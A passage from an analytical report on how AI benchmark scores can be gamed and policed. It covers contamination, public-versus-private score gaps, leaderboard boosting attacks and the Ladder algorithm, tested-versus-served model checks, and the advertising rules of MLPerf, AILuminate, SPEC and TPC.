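The third party also has to be independent of the companies it tests. Epoch AI lacked this independence when it made FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, because OpenAI funded the benchmark. Epoch AI disclosed this only after OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI later confirmed that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, with a verbal agreement not to train on them. Epoch AI held back about 50 problems as a check.

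Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement. But a company with the problems and solutions can gain an advantage without training on them, by using private runs to choose its configuration. Its rivals can't do this. The problems that Epoch AI held back offer limited protection, because a score of 25% on 50 problems has a standard error of about 6 points. Testing on them would reveal a large advantage but could easily miss one of 5 points.

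Truong and colleagues see a similar risk when a company creates and runs a private benchmark and also sells access or advice to developers. The company might favour its paying customers, even unintentionally. MLCommons has a milder version of the problem, since *AILUMINATE* lists employees of Nvidia, Meta and Google DeepMind among its main authors. MLCommons replies that its directors have a legal duty to the organisation and that several outside suppliers write the prompts. In the pilot, suppliers of the reserve prompts had to sign strict non-disclosure terms. MLCommons did not share these prompts "broadly" with its working groups, so it is unclear whether some members saw them.

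MLCommons also argues that companies have little long-term incentive to cheat on a safety test. This is unconvincing, because a company benefits from a good grade as soon as it appears, and may have replaced the model by the time anyone finds a problem. NIST has no member companies to please, but it answers to a government that has already stopped NIST's centre for advanced models from publishing assessments.

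A standards body could at least require the operator to disclose who paid for the test and who has seen any of the questions before the first score is published. Under that rule, readers would have known about OpenAI's access to FrontierMath questions when they saw the 25% score.

### Private questions with a public design

Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and making its design public. The content consists of the questions, the answer key, the rule for matching answers to the key, and the formula that turns the marks into a score. The design consists of what the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so.

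The model for these tests is the SAT. The College Board, which runs the SAT, keeps current questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well the scores predict college grades. Outsiders can therefore argue about whether the test is fair and relevant without seeing the current questions. HELM, a benchmark from Stanford University, publishes all its prompts, answers and scoring, which lets anyone check it but also lets developers train on it. SEAL, a set of leaderboards from the data company Scale AI, reveals broad categories but neither the datasets nor the details of the design, so readers must take much of it on trust.

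The argument is persuasive for questions and answer keys, but less so for the scoring formula, because an operator that keeps the formula private can change it after seeing the results. Suppose one model gets 80% in coding and 60% in mathematics, and its rival gets 65% and 74%. With equal weights, the first model wins by half a point. If coding counts for 40% and mathematics for 60%, the rival wins by 2.4 points. Truong and colleagues are not entirely consistent about the formula, since they list it among the things to hide but elsewhere call for open scoring criteria.

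For a sales comparison, the operator should publish the scoring formula in advance. If it wants to keep the weights secret so that developers have to work on everything, it can give an outsider a hash of the weights before the first test. It can do the same with the questions and answer key. When it retires the test and publishes the material, anyone can use the hashes to confirm that it used the same questions, answer key and weights throughout.

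Publishing retired questions would also let outsiders find the errors, though too late for buyers who had relied on the scores. Not every operator can do this. NIST often keeps its face recognition data secret even after an evaluation has ended, and AILuminate's prompts include requests that MLCommons would have good reason not to circulate. The standards body could instead appoint an outside examiner to check a random sample of questions under a confidentiality agreement and publish the error rate. If 6 of 200 sampled questions had wrong answer keys, readers would know that about 3% of the marks were doubtful and that a one-point lead meant very little.

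## Models that are retrained or replaced after the test

Even a well-run secret test measures only the model submitted, as it was on the day of the test. A developer can tune a model to a test whose format it knows, improve it through repeated submissions, or sell a different model from the one tested. Confirming that customers get the tested model addresses only the last of these problems, which better test questions can't solve.

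### Training on similar tasks

A developer can raise a benchmark score without copying its questions. If the developer knows that a test consists of bug reports from Python projects, it can collect thousands of other bug reports, have a model work through them and train the model on the successful attempts. The model may become a better programmer, but it also learns habits useful mainly in the test, such as what form the answer has to take and when to stop looking for the bug.

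In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) distinguish training on the test task from training on the test data, and don't consider the former malpractice. But it distorts comparisons, because some developers do more of it than others. The researchers correct for this by giving every model the same task-specific training before testing it. In a figure that the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems published with the study, newer models seem to get more out of a given amount of computing power on MMLU than older ones, but after the correction both groups follow the same trend. An evaluator can apply this correction to any model it can download, but to a commercial model only if the maker lets outsiders train it.

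*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) examined how far the gains from such training carry over to other work. The study took seven open models that other groups had trained on recorded solutions to tasks like those in SWE-bench, and compared each with the model it was built from. Three of the four tests use code from Django, a web framework that supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-benchVerified. In these tests, the models had to write missing code from its description, complete half-written code, or repair broken code. The fourth test, LiveCodeBench, consists of self-contained programming problems. The table shows the change in score in percentage points.

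| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Writing | Completing | Repairing | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
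| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Every model improved greatly on SWE-bench, but 18 of the 28 other results got worse. Half of the 28 changes are smaller than 3 points and could be due to chance, since each test has only about 350 tasks and each model had one attempt. Two models, SWE-agent-LM-7B and OpenHands LM 32B, sometimes failed to follow the instructions, which explains some of the largest losses. Shibaev and colleagues also ran their tests without an agent harness, so the tests don't measure how well a model solves problems in many steps, which may be much of what the training taught.

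Shibaev and colleagues' own training experiments are easier to interpret. They trained two models on each of the three Django tasks separately. All six models improved by 5 to 23 points on the task they were trained on, but 13 of the 18 results on the other tests fell. Leading commercial models may behave differently. The researchers note that large developers usually report gains across a broad range of benchmarks, which is better evidence of general improvement.

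Fixing the method in advance doesn't stop this kind of tuning, so a standards body could require results on several different kinds of task and announce a test's subject without revealing the format of every task.

### Public questions and unseen ones

An evaluator can detect training on the questions themselves by comparing a model's scores on published and unpublished ones, as with AILuminate's practice and hidden prompts. The best-known example is GSM1k, a private counterpart to a popular set of school arithmetic problems. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, cites drops of up to 13% on GSM1k, while *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives a maximum of eight percentage points, the figure in a revised version of the GSM1k study. Many of the leading models showed little or no drop, so a standard deduction from every model's public score would penalize developers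 who had done nothing wrong.

*NitiBench+* builds in this check by dividing its questions into a published part, a secret part for the leaderboard, and a reserve of 672 questions to replace the secret part if it leaks. The published and secret parts are as alike as possible, and tests with 13 models confirmed the similarity.

Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Atlas*, report such gaps for leading commercial models. MCP-Atlas, one of the 13 benchmarks in Google's table for Gemini 3.5 Flash, tests whether an agent can find and combine the right tools, such as a search engine and a database. The researchers randomly divided its 1,000 tasks into a public and a private half and ran 20 models on both:

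| Models | Public score minus private score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | +8.4 points on average (+7.0 to +9.6) |
| Google | +5.2 points on average |
| Anthropic | +4.8 points on average |
| Open-source | +3.8 points on average |
| Kimi K2.5, the only model to do better on the private half | −0.8 points |

Bandi and colleagues warn against treating these gaps as evidence of training on the public tasks. For a single model, a random split of 1,000 tasks produces a gap with a standard error of about 3 points. All 20 models also attempted the same tasks, so if the public half happened to be easier, nearly every model would do better on it. OpenAI's o3 Pro came out in June 2025, months before the tasks were published, and it too has a gap of at least 7 points, which can't come from training on published tasks. Models from one company tend to do badly on the same tasks, which could explain why the gaps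 differ between companies.

Whatever causes the gaps, they affect comparisons. The average OpenAI model would gain 3.6 points relative to the average Anthropic model if scores came from the public half instead of the private half. A seller that may choose which half to report can exploit this, so a standards body should require both scores.

Unseen questions don't reveal the kind of tuning that Shibaev and colleagues studied. A model trained on thousands of similar bug reports will also do well on new bug reports, so the gap between its public and private scores will be small. The model's weakness shows only when an evaluator gives it a different kind of task.

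### How scores reveal secret answers

A developer can also learn about a secret test from the scores it receives. Suppose a competition hides the answers to its 500 yes-or-no questions but returns a score for every list of answers a participant submits. A participant who knows nothing about the subject submits 100 lists of random guesses, keeps the half or so that score above 50%, and then answers each question the way most of those lists did.

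This combined list will get about 60% of the answers right. Each list that was kept agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. Picking the highest-scoring of the 100 lists would give about 55.6%. On new questions, either method would score 50%. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, call this a boosting attack and prove that with k submissions and n questions, the false gain grows in proportion to √(k/n).

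The attack doesn't work directly on a test with secret questions, because the developer can't choose the answer to each one. But the developer can make a small change to its model, submit the model and keep the change if the score rises. Some of the changes it keeps will have helped only on those particular questions, and over many rounds these chance gains add up, even though the questions stay secret.

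Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, protects its final rankings by dividing the hidden answers into two parts. Participants see scores from one part during the competition, and Kaggle uses the other part once, at the end, to choose the winner. A permanent leaderboard for commercial models can't easily do the same because it has no end date. Kaggle also rounds its public scores, but when Blum and Hardt wrote, it rounded them to five decimal places, which is far too precise to stop the attack. Rounding starts to help only when the steps are larger than about 1/√n, where n is the number of questions. For 500 questions, that is about 4.5 percentage points.

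The operator can also draw new questions for every submission. Truong and colleagues point out that the same model would get a different score each time, which makes it harder for a developer to benefit from small adjustments. But the scores are also noisier, and the operator needs a large supply of questions.

### The Ladder algorithm

Blum and Hardt's solution is to tell participants less. The organiser first chooses a margin, η, and then treats each submission as follows:

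1. Calculate the submission's score on the hidden answers.
2. Compare it with the participant's best published score.
3. If the new score is higher by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and publish it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, publish the old best score again and keep the new one secret.

With 500 questions and a margin of 2 points, five submissions might go like this:

| Submission | Actual score | Score to beat | Published score |
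|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.4% | None | 70% |
| 2 | 71.6% | 72% | 70% |
| 3 | 68.8% | 72% | 70% |
| 4 | 72.6% | 72% | 72% |
| 5 | 73.8% | 74% | 72% |

The participant can't see small differences between the scores of their submissions, which they would need to adjust a model to the hidden answers. A submission of random guesses also becomes less likely to beat the published best score as that score rises, so the organiser rarely has to reveal anything new.

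The algorithm's error is the largest difference, at any point in the competition, between the published score and the true accuracy of the best submission so far. Blum and Hardt prove that with a suitable margin this error is, with high probability, at most a constant times

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

The number of submissions k appears only inside the logarithm in the Ladder's error bound, so even a thousand extra submissions make little difference. On an ordinary leaderboard, four times as many submissions can double the error. Ignoring the logarithm, the Ladder needs about eight times as many questions to halve its error bound. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) reduces this to about 5.7 times with a randomized version. Blum and Hardt show that any method needs at least about four times as many.

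The Ladder's guarantee is weak for tests of ordinary size. With 500 questions, 100 submissions and the best possible margin, Blum and Hardt's full formula allows an error of up to 42 percentage points at 95% confidence. Guaranteeing an error below 5 points would take roughly 280,000 questions. But the formula covers the worst case, and the Ladder did much better in experiments. When Blum and Hardt ran the boosting attack on 4,000 hidden answers, the ordinary leaderboard soon became badly inaccurate, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from picking the best of the same number of random lists.

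They also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions by 200 teams in a Kaggle competition on judging the quality of photographs. The ranking hardly changed. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder does little harm when nobody is cheating. Both experiments used a version that automatically sets the margin at one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. That would be 2.05 points in the earlier example of two models whose answers to 500 questions correlate at 0.5.

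A company could weaken the Ladder by submitting under several names. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of questions needed for a given accuracy rises in proportion to the number of accounts, so if a company used ten accounts instead of one, the test would need ten times as many questions to stay as accurate. A standards body would have to count a company, its subsidiaries, and any partners that submit on its behalf as one participant.

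The Ladder also suits competitions better than product comparisons. If a company replaces a model that scored 72% with a cheaper one that scores 65%, the leaderboard still shows 72%. That works for competitors, who care about the best submission, but a buyer needs the score of the model on sale. An operator could fix this by listing each released model separately and stating only whether it was significantly better than its predecessor, significantly worse or similar. This would reveal slightly more about the hidden answers than Blum and Hardt's version does.

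### Limiting the number of submissions

NIST uses a simpler rule for its face recognition tests: it limits how often a developer may submit. If a test allowed one submission every four months, a developer could submit three variants a year. In the 500-question example, the best of three equally good, uncorrelated variants would score 1.7 points too high on average, compared with 5.1 points for the best of 100. The developer would also have only two chances a year to act on an earlier score.

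Such a limit is easy to explain and enforce, and every submission gets an accurate score. It works less well for products that change quickly. A chatbot maker that releases a new model every two months would have to leave half of them untested, and would presumably submit the ones it expected to do well. The standards body could reduce this problem by allowing one test per released product and none for unreleased variants.

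### The Llama 4 that people couldn't download

When Meta released Llama 4, it advertised that a version of one model, Maverick, had come second on Chatbot Arena. Meta had chosen that version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, from its 27 private variants, and it was a different model from the Maverick that anyone could download. Meta's announcement mentioned an "experimental chat version", but a reader could easily assume that the ranking applied to the released model.

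In the statement Willison quotes, the site's operators said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the experimental model to appeal to human voters. They published more than 2,000 of the model's battles so that people could judge the answers for themselves, promised to tighten their policies, and added the downloadable version to the site, where it ranked about 32nd.

Arena currently marks some scores as preliminary until fresh votes come in. This helps only if those votes are about the same model that customers get. Arena can ensure this for a downloadable model by running the published files itself, but for a closed model it relies on what the maker's servers send back.

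### A product that changes every month

In MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark, a score belongs to a "system under test", meaning a complete, fixed chatbot. The system covers every step between receiving a prompt and returning an answer, including the language model, any filters, any tool that looks up documents, the temperature and the system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model). Any change that affects this process creates a different system under the benchmark's rules.

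Under this rule, Meta could not have used the experimental Maverick's result for the downloadable one. But the rule is awkward for ordinary products. Suppose a company updates its chatbot on the first day of every month, and MLCommons tests the March version. If the grade comes out in mid-April, the company has already replaced the version it describes. By the end of December, the company will have updated the chatbot nine times since the test, and a customer who relies on the grade will be using an untested system.

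The company could have every version tested. With 12 versions a year and 12,000 prompts in the official test, that would take 144,000 answers a year in each language. It would also expose the hidden prompts to the company's servers 12 times a year and give the company 12 chances at a lucky grade. Most of the updates might be trivial, since even correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt counts as a change if it affects the answers at all. But replacing the language model could change every answer.

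MLCommons ties each official score to a benchmark release, and its published rules for version 1.1 set no expiry date for grades. As a compromise, a standards body could require the company to keep a dated list of changes, require a new test whenever the product gets a new language model or filter, and have the benchmark's operator test the current product at random, unannounced times. The grade would then include the date and version of the system that earned it.

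### Checking which model customers get

The easiest check uses dated snapshots. Many providers give each version of a model its own identifier and let developers request that version, so the model doesn't change when the provider releases an update. Evaluators can check the identifier after every call, as the researchers who tested models on physics did. But the provider supplies the identifier and may leave it unchanged after changing a filter or switching to a compressed copy of the model to save money. Providers also withdraw old snapshots, and people who use a chatbot through its website usually can't request one.

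An outsider can rerun the benchmark to see whether the score has changed, but this misses small changes. If a model's accuracy falls from 70% to 68% and the old and new answers correlate at 0.5, a tester needs about 4,100 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the drop, far more than the 198 in GPQA-Diamond.

Comparing the text of the answers is more sensitive than comparing scores, because a modified model often words its answers differently even when it gets just as many right. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected several answers to each prompt from an online service and from a reference copy of the model, and tested statistically whether both sets could have come from the same model. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77% across a range of alterations. In summer 2024 they applied it to 31 services that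 offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers detectably different from those of the model files Meta had published. At the usual 5% significance level, one would expect only one or two false alarms.

This method has several limits:

- Closed models have no public reference copy, so the evaluator has to save a large set of answers on the day of the test and compare later answers with those.
- A positive result shows that the model's behaviour has changed but not that it has become worse. The cause may be a harmless change in hardware or software.
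- A dishonest provider that recognises the test prompts can send them to the original model and serve a cheaper one to everybody else. The evaluator therefore has to use varied prompts from ordinary customer accounts.

Cryptographic attestation, which the double-blind pilot with Google used only for the evaluation, could provide stronger evidence that customers are getting the model that was tested. During the benchmark, the evaluator would record a hash of the model and the software that runs it. A customer's program could later request a signed hash from the provider's secure enclave and stop if it differed. The hash would have to cover filters and other parts of the product, and even harmless updates would change it, so someone would have to approve each new version.

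### How quickly comparisons age

A comparison also becomes less useful when better models appear, even if the tested models haven't changed. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured this effect in academic research. They searched 112,303 records published between January 2022 and April 2026 and found 18,574 papers that tested language models on work in fields such as medicine, law and coding. For each paper, they compared the best model tested with the best model publicly available at the time of the test.

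The researchers measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number and gives GPT-5, from August 2025, a value of 150. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart in 2025, differ by 7.9 points. The average gap grew by about 4 points a year. Of the 3,868 papers from 2026, 185 had GPT-3.5 or an older model as their best, partly because the researchers generally counted "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5 when a paper gave no version.

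The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't say when the tests took place. Gringras and Salahshoor found a date in only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full. For the others, they assumed testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. These papers may be more careful than average, so the lower figure doesn't prove the larger estimate wrong, but it does show how much that estimate depends on the missing dates.

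Gringras and Salahshoor also tried other assumptions about the delay, and their results give a rough idea of how quickly a comparison goes out of date. The median gap between a tested model and the best one available is 14.84 points if the tests took place on the day of publication, and 3.83 if they took place up to a year earlier. A year therefore adds about 11 points, which is more than the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

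Just over half of the abstracts in the audit also drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested, which makes it harder for readers to notice that a result is out of date. Companies' own comparison tables start out much fresher than the academic papers in the audit, because a developer normally publishes its table on the day it releases the model. But the rivals' results may be months old by then, and the table often stays online long after the rivals have released better models.

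Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist that includes the exact model version, the evaluation date, the reasoning mode and the tools available. For commercial comparisons, a standards body could require the version and test date next to every score, including rivals' scores. It could also set an expiry date for each comparison, such as six months after the oldest test or when a company replaces one of the models, whichever comes first.

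## Control over what companies may claim, and who enforces it

A standards body needs some power over what a company publishes to put test dates or expiry dates on its advertisements. An industry consortium has no legal authority over advertising, but it owns the name of its benchmark. MLCommons has registered "MLPerf" as a trademark in the United States and other countries, and lets others use the name only to state their scores accurately and only under its conditions.

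Trademark law supports this only in part. ANA (2024), the trade association of American advertisers, explains that the Lanham Act, the main federal trademark law, forbids uses that may confuse people about who made or approved a product. But people may not need permission to use a trademark just to refer to the thing it names, which lawyers call nominative use. MLCommons would have a strong case against a company that falsely called its score "MLPerf verified". It would probably have a weaker one against a company that reported an unofficial score accurately but left out a footnote. Contracts cover some of what trademark law does not, because companies that submit official results agree to follow the rules.

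### What MLPerf's rules change in an advertisement

A company may publish an MLPerf result without submitting it for review, but it must write "unverified" next to each score and state that MLCommons has not verified the result. It may compare MLPerf results only with other MLPerf results, and only if they come from the same benchmark and scenario in compatible versions. It must state any differences between them in version, division, category, verification or number of chips.

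Suppose a server maker called Acme publishes this advertisement:

> MLPerf proves that Acme's Falcon trains AI twice as fast as Borealis's Kite while using half the power. It's also five times as fast as Cirrus's Plume!

Acme fine-tuned the model Llama 2 70B in 10 minutes on 16 chips in its own laboratory and never submitted the result. Borealis has a verified result of 20 minutes on 8 chips, with no power measurement. Acme estimated the power use from the chips' rated consumption. It took the Plume's speed from a Cirrus brochure, which reported the result of a different test.

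| Acme's words | MLPerf rule | What Acme has to do |
|---|---|---|
| "MLPerf proves it" | Don't suggest that MLCommons endorses a product | Delete the phrase |
| "trains AI" | Identify the company, benchmark, version and system | Name the exact benchmark and version |
| "twice as fast" | Label unverified scores and disclose differences | Add the label and the chip counts |
| "on half the power" | Use only power measured by MLPerf's own method | Delete the claim |
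| "five times as fast as Cirrus's Plume" | Don't compare MLPerf results with other results | Delete the claim |

The corrected advertisement might read:

> Acme achieved an unverified score of 10 minutes on the MLPerf® Training v6.0 Llama 2 70B benchmark, using a Falcon with 16 chips. Borealis achieved a verified score of 20 minutes, using a Kite with 8 chips. Both systems are in the closed division and the "available on-premise" category.

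Acme also needs a legible footnote with the source and result number of Borealis's score and the date Acme retrieved it. In the footnote, Acme has to warn that unverified results may use methods inconsistent with the MLPerf specification.

Readers can now see that the Falcon had twice as many chips. Each system used 160 chip-minutes, so the advertisement no longer suggests that Acme's chips are faster. But the rules don't require Acme to disclose that it ran the test 50 times, or that it lost to Borealis on every other benchmark.

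The rules also control when companies may publish. Submitters have to wait for the official release, which for Training v6.0 was at 8 a.m. Pacific time on 16 June 2026. Companies that submitted nothing, such as Acme, have to wait another two weeks. Verified results therefore appear first, but Acme can spend the two weeks rerunning the test until it beats the published scores.

MLCommons lets submitters promote their own results on release day. Its *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026) contains descriptions of about 300 words written by the companies, with a disclaimer that these are not MLCommons' views. AMD begins its description by announcing its most comprehensive Training submission so far.

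### What happens to a company that breaks the rules

Anyone can report a violation by email. MLCommons' executive director and the chairs of the relevant working group decide whether the complaint is justified and, if it is, ask the company to fix the problem. If they can't reach an agreement with the company, the working group can vote on the matter.

The company has three business days from MLCommons' notice to take the material down. Suppose an advertisement appears on a Monday, a rival complains on Tuesday and MLCommons confirms the violation a week later. The company can then leave the advertisement up until Friday, 11 days after it first appeared, when a product launch is no longer news.

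MLCommons lists several possible penalties. It can ask for corrections, have a company that made a false claim at a conference correct it publicly, or issue its own statement. It can also ban the company from submitting results and, if the violations continue, permanently mark its results as non-compliant. A ban would be serious for a chip maker that enters every round but would not affect Acme, which never submits results.

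MLCommons doesn't have to announce violations, so a company that quietly corrects its advertisement may leave no public trace. Well-documented MLPerf violations are hard to find, but they would be hard to find even if violations were common.

### AILuminate's ban on unofficial results

MLCommons is much stricter about AILuminate, its safety test for chatbots. The *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid anyone to publish a result that does not come from the official test, even with a label saying so. Developers may discuss practice results internally if they mark them as unofficial. A company may advertise an official result by linking to MLCommons' website or stating the overall grade, together with the system tested, the language and the test version.

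Without the ban, a developer could train on the public practice prompts, run the practice test 20 times and advertise the best grade. Many readers would forget that a "very good" grade was labelled "unofficial". MLCommons also grades each of the 12 hazards separately, so a chatbot that is only "fair" overall may have a few excellent grades. The rule about overall grades stops developers from advertising only those.

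The ban also covers people who have nothing to sell, because the guidelines have no exception for researchers or journalists. Suppose a university group runs the 1,200 openly licensed demo prompts on a popular chatbot and gets dangerous answers to 96 of them, or 8%. The group couldn't publish that result, even though customers would want to know it. It also couldn't publish a study of how well practice grades predict official ones, because the study would have to include practice results. The ban therefore protects MLCommons from criticism as well as buyers from misleading claims.

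It is uncertain whether MLCommons could enforce the ban against a critic. On another page, MLCommons describes the rule more narrowly, saying that companies can't publish online practice results with its name and trademark. Nominative use might protect an accurate critical report that named AILuminate, although the licence for the practice prompts could impose further limits. The risk of a lawsuit may still deter a small research group from publishing such a report.

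The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a consortium that publishes speed tests for computers, has a milder rule. Its fair use rules, updated in May (SPEC, 2026), allow researchers to publish numbers from runs that don't meet its requirements, as long as they make this clear. SPEC suggests writing "(nc)", for "non-compliant", after each mention of the metric. Tables and graphs need enough context that they won't mislead readers if someone copies them out of the paper.

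MLCommons could keep its ban for companies that sell AI systems and adopt SPEC's rule for everyone else. Critics would have to disclose who paid for their work, since otherwise a company could hire a laboratory to publish bad results about a rival.

### The Intel compiler case

SPEC has also had to deal with manipulation on a large scale. Its CPU 2017 suite measures how fast a computer runs a set of programs. The programs come as source code, so testers need a compiler to translate them into instructions for a particular processor. SPEC allows compilers to make changes that speed up many kinds of software. But it ruled that Intel's compiler had made a change of "narrow applicability" to one test program, 523.xalancbmk, based on advance knowledge of its code and data. Such a change would be unlikely to benefit customers' own software much.

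The ruling came late for one affected server. According to SPEC (2023), the compiler had been available since May 2022, and SPEC published the server's result on 11 April 2023. The page with the warning dates from 29 January 2024, more than nine months after publication and about 20 months after the compiler's release.

The reported number of affected results grew as journalists looked into the case. A day after ServeTheHome published *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024), its *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* put the total above 2,500. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* gives more than 2,600 and reports that the problem affected compiler versions 2022.0 to 2023.0.

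It is less clear how SPEC discovered the problem. Morphy's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests* attributes the discovery to an internal audit, which SPEC's note doesn't mention. ServeTheHome suspects SPEC had known for some time, because the note appeared only after Intel removed the optimisation from a newer version.

ServeTheHome checked the effect by comparing two servers with nearly identical processor cores. The newer server ran at higher clock speeds and used the newer compiler. It was faster on nine of the ten programs but clearly slower on 523.xalancbmk.

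Morphy cites estimates from the technology site Phoronix that the optimisation raised the overall score by up to 9% in the speed version of the test and about 4% in the throughput version. The overall score is a geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten programs' scores. A compiler that sped up only one program would have to make it about 2.4 times as fast (1.09¹⁰) to raise the overall score by 9%, and about 1.5 times as fast to raise it by 4%.

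SPEC left the old scores in its database with the note attached, although headlines called the benchmarks "invalidated", and said only that it would publish no more results that used the optimisation. Most of the affected results were for a generation of Intel processors that already had a successor, so many buyers had presumably chosen by then.

Server makers such as xFusion and HPE submitted some of the flagged results. They had used Intel's compiler and may not have known what it did. A rule that punishes only the company submitting a result can leave the responsible supplier unpunished. SPEC could still identify the affected results, because every result page lists the exact compiler version. Results for the successor suite also state a compiler category, and a June 2026 record lists Intel's compiler under "Vendor" (SPEC, 2026). SPEC doesn't connect this new field with the Intel case.

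### Oracle's ten-thousand-dollar fine

The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), a consortium for database benchmarks, acted faster against Oracle for advertising a benchmark win before it had an official result. On 27 August 2009, Oracle began to advertise that its database on Sun computers was faster than an IBM system on TPC-C, a test of how many transactions a system can process per minute. Oracle said it would announce its score on 14 October.

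iTnews' *Oracle fined $11,500 over misleading ads* (the amount is in Australian dollars) reports that IBM complained. On 29 September, 33 days after the campaign began, TPC's *Transaction Processing Performance Council Reprimands Oracle Corporation* (2009) announced a fine and ordered Oracle to stop the advertisements. The council could do this because Oracle was a member and had to follow its policies.

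Oracle's fine was only US$10,000, according to eWeek's *Oracle Fined, Reprimanded for Unsubstantiated Benchmark Claim in Ad*. The computer system in Oracle's later official entry cost $18 million. Fines were rare. Slashdot's *Oracle Fined For Benchmark Claims* (2009) reports that Microsoft received the previous one, for $5,000, in 2005.

Oracle's system later beat IBM's. TPC's *Sun SPARC Enterprise T5440 Cluster with Oracle Database 11g* (2009) records 7.65 million transactions per minute, compared with about 6 million for IBM. The penalty was still justified, because nobody could check the claim when Oracle made it. If companies could advertise wins in advance, a company that later lost could just not mention the result.

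### Claims outside a consortium's control

A company can avoid all these rules by using a different benchmark or none. Acme could advertise that the Falcon is "twice as fast in our own tests", and MLCommons couldn't object on trademark grounds. Google's table for Gemini 3.5 Flash uses no MLCommons benchmarks, so MLCommons' messaging rules don't apply to it.

Companies that use a consortium's benchmark can still choose a flattering basis for comparison. SPEC's fair use rules include a joking example of a company that claims the best result among systems with Art Deco paint. A competitor might call this comparison silly, but that alone wouldn't violate the rules as long as the company stated the basis.

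In a post about its 2026 compilers, Intel labels its SPEC CPU 2017 figures "estimated" and reports up to 73% higher integer throughput than with GCC 8, a free compiler from 2018, at a moderate optimisation setting. The label and the stated baseline let readers see what Intel compared, but a customer who already uses a newer free compiler would probably gain less.

Advertising law applies whatever benchmark a company uses. In the United States, advertisers need evidence for factual claims, and the amount depends on several factors. The most important is typically how much evidence experts in the field consider reasonable, according to ANA's guide to advertising law (2024). A regulator or rival could therefore try to use NIST's voluntary practices as evidence of what experts expect from an AI benchmark comparison. Obvious exaggeration and claims that nobody can measure, probably including "our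 most inspiring model yet", count as "puffery" and need no evidence. A company would need evidence for a measurable claim such as "ten points better at coding".

Another case involving Oracle shows how performance claims can be policed without a consortium. Oracle ran newspaper advertisements claiming that its Exadata server was "5x Faster Than IBM … Or you win $10,000,000". IBM complained to the National Advertising Division, which investigates claims as part of the advertising industry's self-regulation. The division's *NAD Determines Oracle Acted Properly in Discontinuing Performance Claim* (2012) reports that it rejected the idea that the advertisement merely announced a contest. A reasonable reader could conclude that every Exadata system was five times as fast as every IBM Power system, and Oracle had supplied no speed tests to support this.

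The division required evidence for every reasonable interpretation of the advertisement, including ones Oracle hadn't intended. This principle could help against selective reporting. Suppose an AI company advertises "the best model for coding" after winning on one coding benchmark and losing on four others. The winning score may be accurate, but it doesn't support the general claim. A consortium that only checked whether the company had quoted the consortium's benchmark correctly would find nothing wrong.

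Self-regulation is weaker than a court, however. A competitor had to bring the complaint, and Oracle permanently withdrew the advertisement but was not fined. Oracle said it disagreed with the findings but would take the division's concerns into account in similar advertising.

Legal caution can also lead to worse comparisons. Dykema's *Legal Primer*, a law firm's guide to comparative advertising, says that companies may use a competitor's trademark to identify its product. It advises them to check claims about competitors against those competitors' own websites and advertising. This advice is sensible for prices and feature lists, but for AI benchmarks it encourages companies to copy scores that their rivals measured with different harnesses and settings, as Google did for several of its benchmarks.

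### When the companies tested also write the tests

A consortium can fairly police its members' advertisements only if the test is fair. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, criticise AI companies for designing and promoting evaluations of the AI they sell. They argue that these evaluations borrow the authority of formal standards without going through the same procedures.

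They define a standard as a technical document based on consensus and the input of experts in the relevant field, often backed by a recognised body. In other industries, people agree on the standard first and then test whether products meet it. In AI, the tests come first, and companies and governments treat the scores as though everyone had agreed on what to measure. With many tests and little consensus on which matter, a company can choose whichever suits it.

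Abdu and Jacobs also describe small consortia of companies that emerged around the 1980s as a faster alternative to traditional standards bodies. The consortia were faster because they consulted a narrower range of interests.

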